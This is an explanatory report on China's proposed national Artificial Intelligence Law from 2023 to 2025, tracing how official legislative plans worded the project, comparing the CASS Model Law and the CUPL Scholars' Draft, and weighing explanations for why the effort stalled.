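# China's planned national AI law and why it stalled, 2023 to 2025

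## What did China announce, and how did the wording change between 2023 and 2025?

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft Artificial Intelligence Law on its legislative work plan for the year, and in May 2024 it listed the draft again. Its 2025 plan no longer named such a law. No Chinese authority published an official draft in those three years. The full texts that circulated were unofficial proposals by scholars, including one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which DigiChina published in English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). In 2026 the State Council put faster work on "comprehensive" AI legislation on its agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

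The title on the 2023 list suggests a comprehensive AI law, one national statute covering AI across sectors, but the State Council published nothing about its contents. China already regulated particular uses of AI through departmental rules, which are binding rules issued by ministries and agencies. By June 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of online content, had rules in force for recommendation algorithms and had circulated a draft for generative AI services. Departmental rules rank below national laws and State Council regulations. Under China's Legislation Law, agencies cannot use them to add to people's duties or reduce their rights without a basis in a law or State Council measure. A national AI law could therefore have given regulators powers they cannot create through their own rules.

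### From ministry to legislature

The State Council drafts many of China's national laws, and the permanent Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) reviews and passes most of them. A few go to the full NPC, which meets once a year. NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature, expected the full NPC to take up about one bill at each remaining session of its current term.

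*国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), the circular containing the State Council's 2025 legislative plan, described the government's part of the lawmaking process. A ministry writes a draft and consults the other ministries whose work it affects. If the draft changes who is responsible for what, creates a permit, requires spending or grants a tax break, the offices in charge of those matters have to agree. The Ministry of Justice reviews the text and may send it back. It is also supposed to refer major disputes between ministries to a higher level so that they don't stall the bill. The State Council then submits the bill to the NPC Standing Committee, which puts drafts online for public comment and usually discusses them at more than one session before a vote. A bill can spend a long time inside the government before the public sees it.

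Both bodies rank their projects in an annual legislative work plan. The State Council separates the bills it plans to submit that year (拟提请) from those it is preparing to submit (预备提请). The NPC Standing Committee lists bills already under review, bills due for a first review, and preparatory items (预备审议项目). The responsible bodies are to research and draft the preparatory items, and the Standing Committee reviews them only "as circumstances warrant" (视情安排审议). NPC Observer (2024) calls these "backup projects" and says most will probably pass eventually, but they are unlikely to come up that year.

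There is also a five-year plan, which needs the approval of the Communist Party's central leadership. It has three categories. Category I holds bills for which conditions are relatively ripe and which the drafters expect to submit within the term. Bills in Category II wait until conditions ripen, and Category III covers broad areas that still need study. NPC Observer (2023), which translated the current plan, noted that even Category I is a non-binding guideline.

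### A draft "in preparation"

The State Council released its 2023 legislative plan on 6 June. The annex, the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists 17 numbered bills under the heading 拟提请全国人大常委会审议, "planned for submission to the NPC Standing Committee for deliberation", and names the ministry or ministries drafting each one. The AI law appears in a run-on list of 34 further bills, which opens with 预备提请全国人大常委会审议, "preparing to submit to the NPC Standing Committee for deliberation". 人工智能法草案, "draft Artificial Intelligence Law", is twenty-fifth on that list, between a radio and television law and a pharmacists law. The annex gives no drafting body for any of the 34, so outsiders could not tell from it which ministry, if any, had started writing the AI law.

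Much of the press read this as a promise. *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reported that a draft would go to the Standing Committee for review that year. TechNode (2023), a news site on Chinese technology, also wrote that the draft "will be submitted", but added that there was no specific timeline. Feng's *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* (2023), in the South China Morning Post, placed the submission of an AI draft "among more than 50 measures up for review". The article had probably added the two lists together (17 + 34 = 51), which obscured the difference between them.

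Some coverage at the time was more careful. The business magazine Caixin wrote in *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) that the State Council had included "preparing" a draft in its work plan and that the timeline remained unclear. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert translated the phrase similarly in *Announced State Council Legislative Work Plan 2023* (2023). The State Council's own English summary (2023) referred to 17 draft laws for deliberation but did not mention AI.

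The 2023 wording suggested that the State Council wanted an AI law at some point and had made a place for one in its plans, but it set no date. Even bills on the submission list could be delayed. The State Council planned to submit a social assistance law in 2023, and the same bill was on the list again in 2025. Preparatory bills, however, can move quickly. Amendments to the accounting and statistics laws were on the preparatory list with the AI law in June 2023, and the NPC Standing Committee first reviewed both in April 2024. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have thought an AI draft possible within a year, but reports that the State Council had announced a draft on that schedule were wrong.

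### The legislature's own wording

The NPC Standing Committee was more reserved than the State Council from the start. It released its 2023 legislative plan on 29 May, eight days before the State Council released its own. NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) lists a telecommunications law and a cybercrime law among the new laws in preparation, but no AI law. The only truly new project due for review that year was a law on patriotic education.

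The five-year plan followed on 7 September 2023. None of its 130 numbered projects, 79 in Category I and 51 in Category II, is an AI law. The plan mentions AI only in the clause at the end of Category I, which leaves room for unlisted business in support of Party decisions. One of the purposes in that clause is 推进科技创新和人工智能健康发展, "advancing scientific and technological innovation and the healthy development of artificial intelligence". This is a weak commitment, because the clause covers making, amending, repealing or interpreting laws, as well as ordinary decisions of the legislature, all to be scheduled "at the appropriate time". The Standing Committee could act on it without passing an AI law, for instance by amending an existing statute. A digital economy promotion law, by contrast, has its own number in Category II and a named drafter, the NPC's Financial and Economic Affairs Committee.

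In May 2024 the two bodies published their plans a day apart. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2024年度立法工作计划* (2024), published on 8 May, scheduled 39 bills for review. It mentions AI at the end of the preparatory items, after the named bills, in the phrase 人工智能健康发展等方面的立法项目, "legislative projects in areas such as the healthy development of artificial intelligence". The fiscal and tax system and internet governance are listed alongside AI, also without a named bill.

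The State Council issued its own plan on 9 May, according to its announcement, *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024). Wininger (2024), in *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan*, counted 21 bills that it intended to submit that year. The draft AI law was only a preparatory item for the second year running, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Some readers again overstated the draft's status. The law firm Akin Gump, in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), told clients that the State Council would submit it in 2024.

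### The name disappears

The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2025年度立法工作计划* (2025) repeated the previous year's AI phrase verbatim and again listed it among the preparatory items. Only a neighbouring subject changed, from internet governance to the handling of unlawful conduct online. In its work report to the full NPC that March, the Standing Committee had promised to intensify research on legislation for AI, the digital economy and big data, according to China Daily. The Standing Committee had not previously named an AI law, so none of this was a retreat.

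The wording changed in the State Council's 2025 legislative plan, which the state news agency Xinhua reported on 14 May in *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025). The sentence on AI reads 推进人工智能健康发展立法工作, "advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence". It comes at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, after the bills and regulations planned for those fields. The annex lists 16 bills for submission and 25 in preparation, none of them an AI law. The 30 administrative regulations that the State Council planned to make or revise don't include one on AI either.

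"Legislative work" (立法工作) is a broad term. Such work could produce a statute, a State Council regulation, or new articles for an existing law. The State Council used a similar formula for outbound investment in the same plan (推进对外投资立法), so the phrasing was not unique to AI. The State Council gave no reason for the new wording. The published plan is marked as abridged (本文有删减), so an AI law is known to be absent only from the public version.

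| Date | Plan | AI law named? | Where AI stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2023 | NPC Standing Committee, 2023 | No | Absent from the new laws on the preparatory list |
| 6 June 2023 | State Council, 2023 | Yes | Preparatory item, one of 34 bills |
| 7 September 2023 | NPC Standing Committee, five-year plan | No | Closing clause of Category I |
| 8 May 2024 | NPC Standing Committee, 2024 | No | Subject area among the preparatory items |
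| 9 May 2024 | State Council, 2024 | Yes | Preparatory item |
| 18 April 2025 (final text) | NPC Standing Committee, 2025 | No | Subject area among the preparatory items |
| 14 May 2025 | State Council, 2025 | No | One sentence on "legislative work" |

The consultancy Trivium China wrote in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". That is true but understates the change, since the law had lost its place on the list. Calling the project cancelled would overstate it. The State Council kept the subject on its plan, and it withdrew no deadline because preparatory items don't have one. It did drop its commitment to a specific, titled bill. Its wording now matched the "healthy development" phrase that the NPC Standing Committee had used since September 2023.

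The AI law was the only bill on the 2023 preparatory list to be replaced by a general phrase about its subject, which suggests that the change was unusual. Of the 34 other bills, ten had moved up to the State Council's submission list by 2025, two of them under changed titles. These ten included revisions of the foreign trade and prisons laws. Twelve remained in preparation under the same names, and most of the others had reached the NPC Standing Committee or its review schedule. The pharmacists law and an amendment on animal and plant quarantine appeared in neither of the 2025 plans.

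### The deputies' proposals of June 2025

A month later, on 17 June 2025, Legal Daily, an authoritative legal newspaper, reported on its front page that several NPC deputies had proposed drafting an AI law with a "comprehensive and scientific" legal framework, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). The law firm Merits & Tree led its June digest, *人工智能月刊* (2025), with the same news and described the proposals as 议案, formal bills put forward at the NPC session. The full NPC had met in March, so the deputies had made their proposals before the State Council published its plan, which did not include an AI law.

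These proposals came from individual members of the National People's Congress (NPC), which has nearly three thousand, but some reports abroad attributed them to larger bodies. Digital Policy Alert's entry *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) attributed the motion to the NPC Standing Committee and summarised some of the content, including state funding and favourable financial policies for innovation. On the blog of the AI auditing company BABL AI, Werner (2025), in *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*, attributed the proposal to the whole legislature.

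Under the Legislation Law, a delegation or a group of at least thirty deputies can introduce a bill. The presidium, which runs the annual session, then decides whether to put it on the agenda or refer it to a specialised committee first. A single deputy can make a suggestion (建议), and the responsible agency must reply. Neither a bill nor a suggestion obliges the State Council to write a draft law or the NPC Standing Committee to schedule one. Deputies' requests do have some influence, and in its 2024 plan the Standing Committee promised to turn more of them into legislation.

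A case from another field gives an idea of the pace of lawmaking. In March 2023 the deputy Bamo Qubumo, a scholar of ethnic literature, suggested speeding up a revision of the law on intangible cultural heritage. 朱 and 马 (2025), two reporters at Legal Daily, write that the suggestion later entered Category II of the five-year plan, where the revision appears in a note to a broader heritage law. More than two years after the suggestion, the State Council's plan of May 2025 still listed the revision as a preparatory item.

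## What would the law have contained, according to the scholars' drafts?

The scholars' drafts are unofficial, and the government had published no draft of its own by 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers. A team under Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) published the first version of its Model Law in August 2023 and has revised it since. Seven authors led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) released a second text, the Scholars' Draft, in March 2024.

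Scholars' drafts have a mixed record in China. A government office once asked a team of scholars to work on a privacy law, and they produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years, and little of their text survives in the Personal Information Protection Law that took effect in 2021, according to Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a forum of expert comments on the CASS text. The CASS drafters have some access to government, since those who wrote version 2.0 included government advisers on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). Their text shows what some people near the process wanted, but it is much weaker evidence of what the State Council intended.

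### The CASS Model Law: a permit before development

Version 1.0, which DigiChina published in English, uses a negative list (负面清单) to sort AI products and services. Those on the list need a government permit, while providers of all others only have to register with the authorities (Article 23). A company needs a permit before it begins research and development as well as before it offers a product (Article 24), so it would have to apply before training a listed model. Listed products are allowed with a permit, although Johanna Costigan, one of the forum's contributors, described the entries as off-limits.

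An applicant must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It needs an emergency plan, working systems for ethics review and data security, and specialist staff for quality, safety, human supervision and compliance (Article 25). The regulator makes a first check within ten working days and decides within 45 days of accepting the application, with a possible extension of ten days (Article 27). If a technical improvement or a new group of users changes the risks, the company must apply again (Article 29). If a product is not on the list, the provider has ten working days after it starts offering the product to file its own name, the product's field of use, the types of algorithm in it and a safety self-assessment (Article 44).

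The number of companies needing a permit would have depended on a list that the draft left to the regulator to write. Under Article 23, the regulator would weigh how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it, or illegally obtained or used it. These criteria suit cybersecurity better than they suit systems that cause harm while working as designed, and they include no threshold of size or capability. The regulator would have had to publish the list at least six months before the law took effect (Article 73).

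Version 1.0 would create a new regulator, the National AI Office, responsible for both the development and the management of AI (Article 12). The office would write rules, organise audits and investigate violations (Article 51). It could also summon a company and order it to suspend an activity (Article 54), or run a sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies get reduced liability (Article 56). Mingli Shi, a contributor to Webster and Zhou's forum, wrote that the drafters wanted to stop several agencies from claiming authority over the same subject. Shi argued that this would work only if a law also limited the authority of existing agencies. Version 1.0 does not set such limits and only requires those agencies to "closely cooperate" (Article 12).

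The Model Law separates developers, who design and train AI, from providers, who offer it commercially or to the public (Article 71). Both must test for security risks before release (Article 33) and guard against harmful bias (Article 37). The provider has most of the continuing duties. It must tell people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 35), explain decisions that greatly affect them (Article 36), and audit its data, models and outputs at least every two years (Article 46). The developer mainly has to help the provider meet these duties. Qiheng Chen, another contributor, called this distinction a major advance on the 2023 rules for generative AI, which treat both as "service providers". Chen argued that under the Model Law, a developer could not use contract wording or claims of business secrecy to avoid its share of the duties.

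Article 43 of version 1.0 is devoted to foundation models. It does not define the term, which usually means a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. The developer of such a model must manage risks to national security, the public interest, individual rights and the economic order. It must also write rules of use and stop serving companies that seriously break the law. It must set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise the model's development. The article also requires the developer to publish a social responsibility report every year, without specifying its contents, although Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the AI safety organisation that arranged the translation, took this to be the independent body's job. These duties apply whatever the model's size and whether or not it is on the negative list.

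Article 4 sets out a general principle that people must always be able to supervise and control AI, but the binding rules on human control cover only AI on the negative list. Under Article 25, permit applicants must have "safe and controllable" technical measures and specialists in human supervision. Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while a system runs by itself.

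Serious violations carry fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue (Article 61). When AI infringes someone's personal rights and causes damage, a developer or provider that neglected its duties must pay compensation unless it proves that it was not at fault (Article 66). The penalty clauses look hurried. Article 63 sets the fine for working without a permit but cites Article 32, which concerns questions from the public, instead of Article 24, which contains the prohibition. The general penalty clause covers Articles 34 to 51, which omits the duty in Article 33 to test before release, perhaps because of another numbering error.

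### The Scholars' Draft: extra duties for "critical AI"

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposed that existing departments supervise AI in their own fields (Article 59) under a national coordination mechanism (Article 58), with no new agency. It had no negative list, and a company would need a permit only where another law or administrative regulation requires one (Article 49).

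The strictest rules apply to "critical AI". Article 50 lists AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that reach "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use. Other laws and regulations could add to the list. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, called these criteria vague, and the draft gives no figures for foundation models.

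The state decides which systems are critical (Article 62). A provider has seven working days to register after receiving notice (Article 53). Developers and providers of critical AI must set up a security management unit and name a responsible person (Article 52). They must assess the system's risks at least once a year, fix what they find and report to the regulator (Article 54). They also need an emergency plan (Article 56). They must disclose security risks to users and give them the means to supervise the system (Article 55).

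Even for ordinary AI, the draft requires every developer or provider to assess security risks before offering a product, including possible bias and effects on the public interest. They must keep the records for at least three years (Article 42). The draft defines "general AI" as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields (Article 94). Its developers must also use value alignment, meaning techniques that bring a system's behaviour into line with human values, and report the results of regular safety assessments to the regulator (Article 77). The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean artificial general intelligence, but the draft's definition does not require human-level ability and is broad enough to include today's chatbots.

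Liability also depends on the category. A provider of ordinary AI pays for damage if it failed in its duties, while a provider of critical AI pays unless it can prove it was not at fault (Article 85). In *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe this as a way to add protection where the risk is high without burdening other providers. Several of them also worked on the CASS Model Law. Version 1.0 of that law put the burden of proof on the company for all AI. If someone builds a harmful product on a foundation model, the model's provider shares liability only if it knew or should have known of the illegal activity and failed to act (Article 90).

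The maximum fine would be 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, slightly more than in the CASS text. Regulators could also temporarily bar responsible managers from senior posts (Article 82). Companies that run an effective compliance system and cooperate with investigators could get lighter penalties or none (Article 93).

Article 24 would let developers train on copyrighted works without permission or payment if the use differs from the work's original purpose, does not interfere with the work's normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner. Developers would have to mark the source conspicuously, which could be hard for a model trained on billions of web pages.

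The draft also gives individuals more specific rights than version 1.0 does. If a decision made by AI alone could significantly affect a person's interests, that person may refuse it and ask for a new one with human participation (Article 35). Employers may not punish or dismiss workers solely on the basis of AI (Article 37), and courts may use AI decisions only for reference (Article 70).

Open-source AI gets the most generous treatment. The state would promote it (Article 19), providers of open-source foundation models would not share liability for what others build with them (Article 90), and the law would not apply to "free and open-source AI" (Article 95). AI Safety in China judged that the Scholars' Draft would burden companies less than the CASS text. That is true for permits and open source, but the Scholars' Draft would require a yearly assessment from providers of critical AI, while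 version 1.0 of the CASS text requires an audit every two years.

### One open model under both drafts

Suppose a Chinese company trains a large general-purpose language model and puts its weights online for anyone to download. The weights are the numerical values a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model without the company's help.

| | CASS Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft, if the model is "free and open-source AI" | Scholars' Draft, if it is not |
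|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Before training and before release, if the model is on the negative list (Art. 24) | None | None, unless another law or regulation requires one (Art. 49) |
| Filing | Within 10 working days of release, if it is off the list (Art. 44) | None | Within 7 working days of notice that it is critical AI (Art. 53) |
| Assessment | Security test before release (Art. 33); safety evaluation and ethics review under national rules (Arts. 39, 40); audit every two years (Art. 46) | None | Before release (Art. 42); yearly if critical (Art. 54); regularly if general AI (Art. 77) |
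| Reports | Public social responsibility report every year (Art. 43) | None | Assessment results to the regulator, if critical or general AI (Arts. 54, 77) |

Under the CASS text, the company could not know whether it needed a permit until the regulator published the list. The law would still apply if the company gave the weights away, because Article 71's definition of AI includes models, and anyone who offers AI to the public is a provider, even if they offer it for free.

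Several of version 1.0's duties make little sense for downloadable weights. Once a company releases a model, it cannot cut off a developer who breaks the law (Article 43) or guarantee that a person can take over a running copy (Article 50). Taking the model down after discovering a flaw (Article 34) would leave existing copies in use. The text also does not settle who must apply for a new permit when someone else's modification changes the risks. The Chinese text defines a developer as someone engaged only (仅从事) in research and development. On a literal reading, which the drafters presumably did not intend, a company that both trains and releases a model is a provider and not a developer, so Article 43 would not apply to it.

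Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft excludes "free and open-source AI" from the law but does not define the term. A company that publishes its model's weights but withholds the training data, or forbids some commercial uses, might not qualify. It is also unclear whether a company would keep the exclusion if it sold access to the same model through an app. Scientific research is excluded too, but the draft leaves unclear whether training a model for release counts as research.

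If Article 95 does apply, it excludes even the largest open-source models from the law, so their developers would have no alignment duty under Article 77. They might also lose the right in Article 24 to train on copyrighted works, because a law that does not apply to open-source AI cannot, read literally, give its developers that right. The special exemption in Article 90 would be unnecessary if Article 95 already excluded every open-source model, which suggests that the drafters had not settled how far the exclusion should reach.

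### Which criticisms did the later versions answer?

Contributors to the DigiChina forum commented on version 1.0 in the month of its release. Shi objected that it lacked criteria for the negative list, and warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology. Jason Zhou likewise found it unclear which capabilities count as high-risk. The two general considerations in Article 23 are a start, but a company could not use them to predict whether it needed a permit.

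Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, saw an overlap between the Model Law and data protection law. Companies could meet some of the new duties through existing work such as privacy notices and impact assessments. However, filings and security assessments might duplicate existing ones, and the Model Law's roles of developer and provider do not match those in the Personal Information Protection Law, which would make it harder to divide liability in contracts. Chen objected that version 1.0 gave open-source models no special treatment, although some come from researchers who cannot afford continuing compliance work.

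CASS and its partners released version 2.0 on 16 April 2024, after a minor revision the previous September. The new version addressed Chen's point at least in part. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported new provisions on open-source communities and guidelines for companies. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said in a talk that year, *AI Policy in China*, that both groups' drafts contained exemptions for open-source AI. Version 1.0 has no such exemptions, so Ng must have meant a later version.

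According to AI Safety in China, Version 3.0, dated 29 March 2025, went further by defining open-source AI and letting developers train open-source models on copyrighted online material unless the creators opt out (Article 21). By contrast, the copyright exception in the Scholars' Draft covers developers in general but may not apply to open-source models.

Shi's criticism had less effect, and the drafters kept the list in both revisions. Akin Gump noted that version 2.0 clearly separates permits from registration to spare companies excessive compliance burdens, but companies still can't tell from this distinction which procedure applies to them. Neither the drafters' summary in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) nor the one by Zhou, Cao and colleagues in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* mentions criteria for the list.

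Version 2.0 at best partly addresses Dorwart's concerns about data law. According to Global Times, it added provisions on training data and personal information during research and development, but the newspaper's report mentions nothing that would remove duplicate filings or reconcile the different roles.

Many of the other changes concerned incentives and ethics. Wang and colleagues report that Version 2.0 added an expert committee on AI ethics, specific duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for investment in AI safety. Version 3.0 would protect whistleblowers who report serious risks or falsified security assessments (Article 70) and require public bodies that develop or use AI to set up ethics reviews (Article 49). The government would have to review its own rules and change those that hinder innovation or compromise safety (Article 24), and a "safe harbor"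 would shield companies from copyright liability under certain conditions (Article 81). Apart from the whistleblower clause, AI Safety in China reports little refinement of the earlier safety proposals.

### Extreme risks in the publications of 2026

In early 2026 both groups turned to the most severe risks of advanced AI. The CASS group published an article on ten core changes planned for version 4.0, which AI Safety in China summarised before the full text was out. One change, on the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models, would require developers to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Another would extend these requirements to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Article 43 of version 1.0 already required risk management for foundation models, but it covered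 only broad categories such as national security and the economic order and did not mention loss of control.

The CUPL group's article is a list of ten research topics in AI law, so it contains no statutory wording. It argues that as AI grows more capable, its risks shift from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". It calls for safety standards for frontier technology, risk warnings, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. Two years earlier, the Scholars' Draft had asked for alignment and regular assessments of general AI, but excluded free and open-source systems from both.

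AI Safety in China said a national law, if one came, was now more likely to cover such risks. It also said CUPL had invited outside experts to contribute, many of whom had helped write the CASS Model Law, and suggested the two efforts might be converging.

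## Why did the effort lose momentum?

Chinese authorities have never fully explained why work on the law slowed or why the State Council dropped its title. They have disclosed a little about the drafting in the NPC committees' annual reports on bills proposed by deputies. According to the reports for 2023, State Council agencies were doing "preliminary research" on AI legislation, particularly on privacy and liability for harm (Changhao, *January 2024*, NPC Observer newsletter, 2024). A year later, the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the work and had a "framework draft" (Changhao, *February 2025*, 2025). Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (2026) found no meaningful update on the law in the reports for 2025.

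A ministry had drafted some text for the law only months before the State Council left the law out of its May 2025 plan. Nobody outside the government knows how complete that text was, and a framework draft may be little more than an outline. Officials, scholars and foreign analysts have suggested several reasons for the slowdown, and more than one could be true.

### Economic growth came first

Singer and Sheehan (2025), analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, link the delay to the economy. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, they argue that Chinese leaders loosen control over technology companies when they feel behind and the economy is weak, and tighten it when they feel strong. Singer and Sheehan place the delay of the AI law in a "Catch-Up Era" that ran from late 2022 to early 2025.

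China faced severe technological and economic pressure in those years. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and the release of ChatGPT the next month showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind. Economic growth fell from 8.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, which Singer and Sheehan call the second-lowest rate in at least forty years. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure.

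Singer and Sheehan's best example of loosening is the rules on generative AI. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that would have made developers ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, a standard nobody could meet. Scholars published proposals for softening it, and companies, notably Baidu, lobbied quietly for the same. The final version of July 2023 adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The NDRC, China's economic planning ministry, was the second of seven agencies to sign it, after the CAC. Signature order is one measure of an agency's influence in China, and Singer and Sheehan take this as a sign that the NDRC was challenging the CAC's dominance of AI policy. The NDRC also promoted a procedure for assessing the economic effects of new regulations, including their effect on business confidence.

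Singer and Sheehan devote only one sentence to the law's delay and cite no official who blamed it on the economy. Better evidence comes from a July 2024 speech by Wang Hongyu, head of the research office of the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission. Speaking about the AI law at a conference in Beijing, Wang said that "not developing" was the greatest insecurity and warned that too much concern for safety could cost China its competitive position. According to Geopolitechs, whose author recorded the speech, Wang also mentioned Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which is often cited as a law that held back the motor vehicle industry.

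The dates fit the growth explanation less well. The State Council first listed the law in June 2023, the same month as the 21.3% figure and between the strict draft on generative AI and the softened rules. It listed the law again in May 2024. Over the same period, the Ministry of Science and Technology moved from preliminary research to a framework draft. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to the best American ones, and the leadership's confidence returned, according to Singer and Sheehan. Under their cycle, control should then have tightened, but four months later the State Council dropped the law's title from its list.

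Singer and Sheehan have a partial answer. They note that in 2025 technological confidence and economic growth moved in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter from a year earlier. They also trace the discussion of a comprehensive AI law to the confident years before ChatGPT, so its 2023 listing may have been left over from that period. Both points are reasonable, but the State Council listed the law in a slump and dropped it after a technological success. If a theory can fit both decisions, their timing gives it little support.

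China tightened control over AI in 2025 by means other than a comprehensive law. Regulators adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content in March, and provincial authorities reportedly began to screen investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's leadership. Cao (2025) reported in *Guardrails needed for AI growth* that deputies and political advisers warned that same month that more regulation was needed. Evidently, the leadership could want more control over AI without wanting a comprehensive law soon.

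A preference for growth is also compatible with a law. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan quoted Wang Jun, a drafter of the CASS Model Law, as saying that clear obligations "can significantly improve the business environment". The NDRC has not consistently resisted technology legislation either. When deputies proposed a law on computer chips in 2024, it replied that the need for one required more research, given the possible effects on industry and competition. Changhao reports no such reply on the AI law, and in July 2026 the NDRC pledged to advance AI legislation (MLex, 2026). The Party's position was also mixed. In the month of Wang's speech, its Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety.

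### Existing rules covered the most urgent problems

By August 2023 the CAC had three sets of departmental rules in force, and Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, describes their main requirements. Under the rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, platforms must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. The rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar content, took effect in January 2023. They require providers to label face swaps and synthetic voices, and to get separate consent before editing a person's face or voice. Under the generative AI rules, providers must record where their training data came from, deal with any illegal content a model produces, and retrain the model. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people also need a security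 assessment and must register with the authorities.

Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan read the increase as a sign that regulators felt able to control what the models produce. Because the rules took effect only on 15 August 2023, the monthly rate rose less steeply than the annual totals, from about 14 services to 20. The figures show that the CAC could process applications faster, but they do not show that the registered services were safe.

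Singer and Sheehan also suggest that officials came to see chatbots as less of a political threat than social media. A chatbot's forbidden answer about Tiananmen is seen by one user, whereas a social media post can spread to millions. Officials who held this view would have had less reason to hurry.

In a July 2024 speech, Wang put other measures ahead of a comprehensive law. Wang said courts and legislators should first interpret existing law, for instance on the use of copyrighted works in training. For particular uses of AI, local governments or the State Council could make rules, as they had for connected vehicles. Where gaps were urgent, the legislature could amend existing laws or pass "small, fast, and nimble" ones. Geopolitechs concluded that China would not enact an AI law for at least two or three years. In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI likewise took a speech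 by a senior NPC official as a possible sign of an incremental approach.

A second NPC official, Zhou Guangquan, vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee, expressed a similar view. He told a forum in Beijing that the legislature saw no immediate urgency for a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025), published on 1 April, six weeks before the State Council released its plan with the changed wording. The two officials' statements are about as close as the public record comes to an official reason, though both men belonged to the legislature, and it was the State Council that removed the title.

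Regulators reasoned the same way about another new industry. In 2025, deputies proposed a law to promote the "low-altitude economy", meaning drones and other low-flying aircraft. The agencies replied that the industry was still in transition and that other countries had no mature experience to learn from. Changhao reports that they preferred to address urgent needs through various kinds of legislation, including lower-level regulations. The caution about an AI law may therefore have had little to do with AI itself.

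The existing rules had obvious gaps, however. The generative AI rules do not apply to a company that only researches a model or uses it internally, so even a very capable model can fall outside them until its developer offers it to the public. Some duties are too vague to enforce, such as the requirement that platforms "actively transmit positive energy". Ng argued that regulators could extend the safety self-assessments to cover new dangers, such as help with biological weapons, without new legislation. In February 2024 a standards committee advised providers to watch for such risks, but it set no concrete tests, and the first draft of the national standard that May left the risks out.

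The 2023 rules on generative AI have "interim" in their title, which leaves room for a more comprehensive law as the technology matures, according to an April 2026 commentary in China Daily. The State Council evidently saw no conflict between the existing rules and an AI law, since all three sets of rules were in force when it listed the law for the second time. The rules help to explain why nobody was in a hurry, but not why the wording changed in 2025 rather than a year earlier.

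### Several agencies share authority over AI

Commenting in the DigiChina forum on the CASS proposal for a National AI Office, Mingli Shi used the Chinese phrase "nine dragons governing the water" (九龙治水), which describes too many regulators with a claim to the same subject. Shi's example was privacy. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, the CAC coordinates the work, but the market regulator, the industry ministry, the police ministry and others still supervise parts of it. In the same forum, Qiheng Chen mentioned "turf battles" over cybersecurity and data protection. Chen thought that nobody could define the limits of a new regulator's powers without first deciding which harms from AI existing laws fail to address.

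Something similar may have slowed the AI law. The Ministry of Science and Technology was drafting it, but the CAC enforced most of the existing rules and the NDRC was gaining influence. Singer and Sheehan describe the science ministry as the leading agency on AI until early 2020 and as "clearly secondary" to the CAC after that. They list the key agencies since early 2025 as "TBD". If the ministry's draft changed who regulates what, the affected agencies would have had to agree to it, and the ministry might have struggled to get their agreement from a weaker position.

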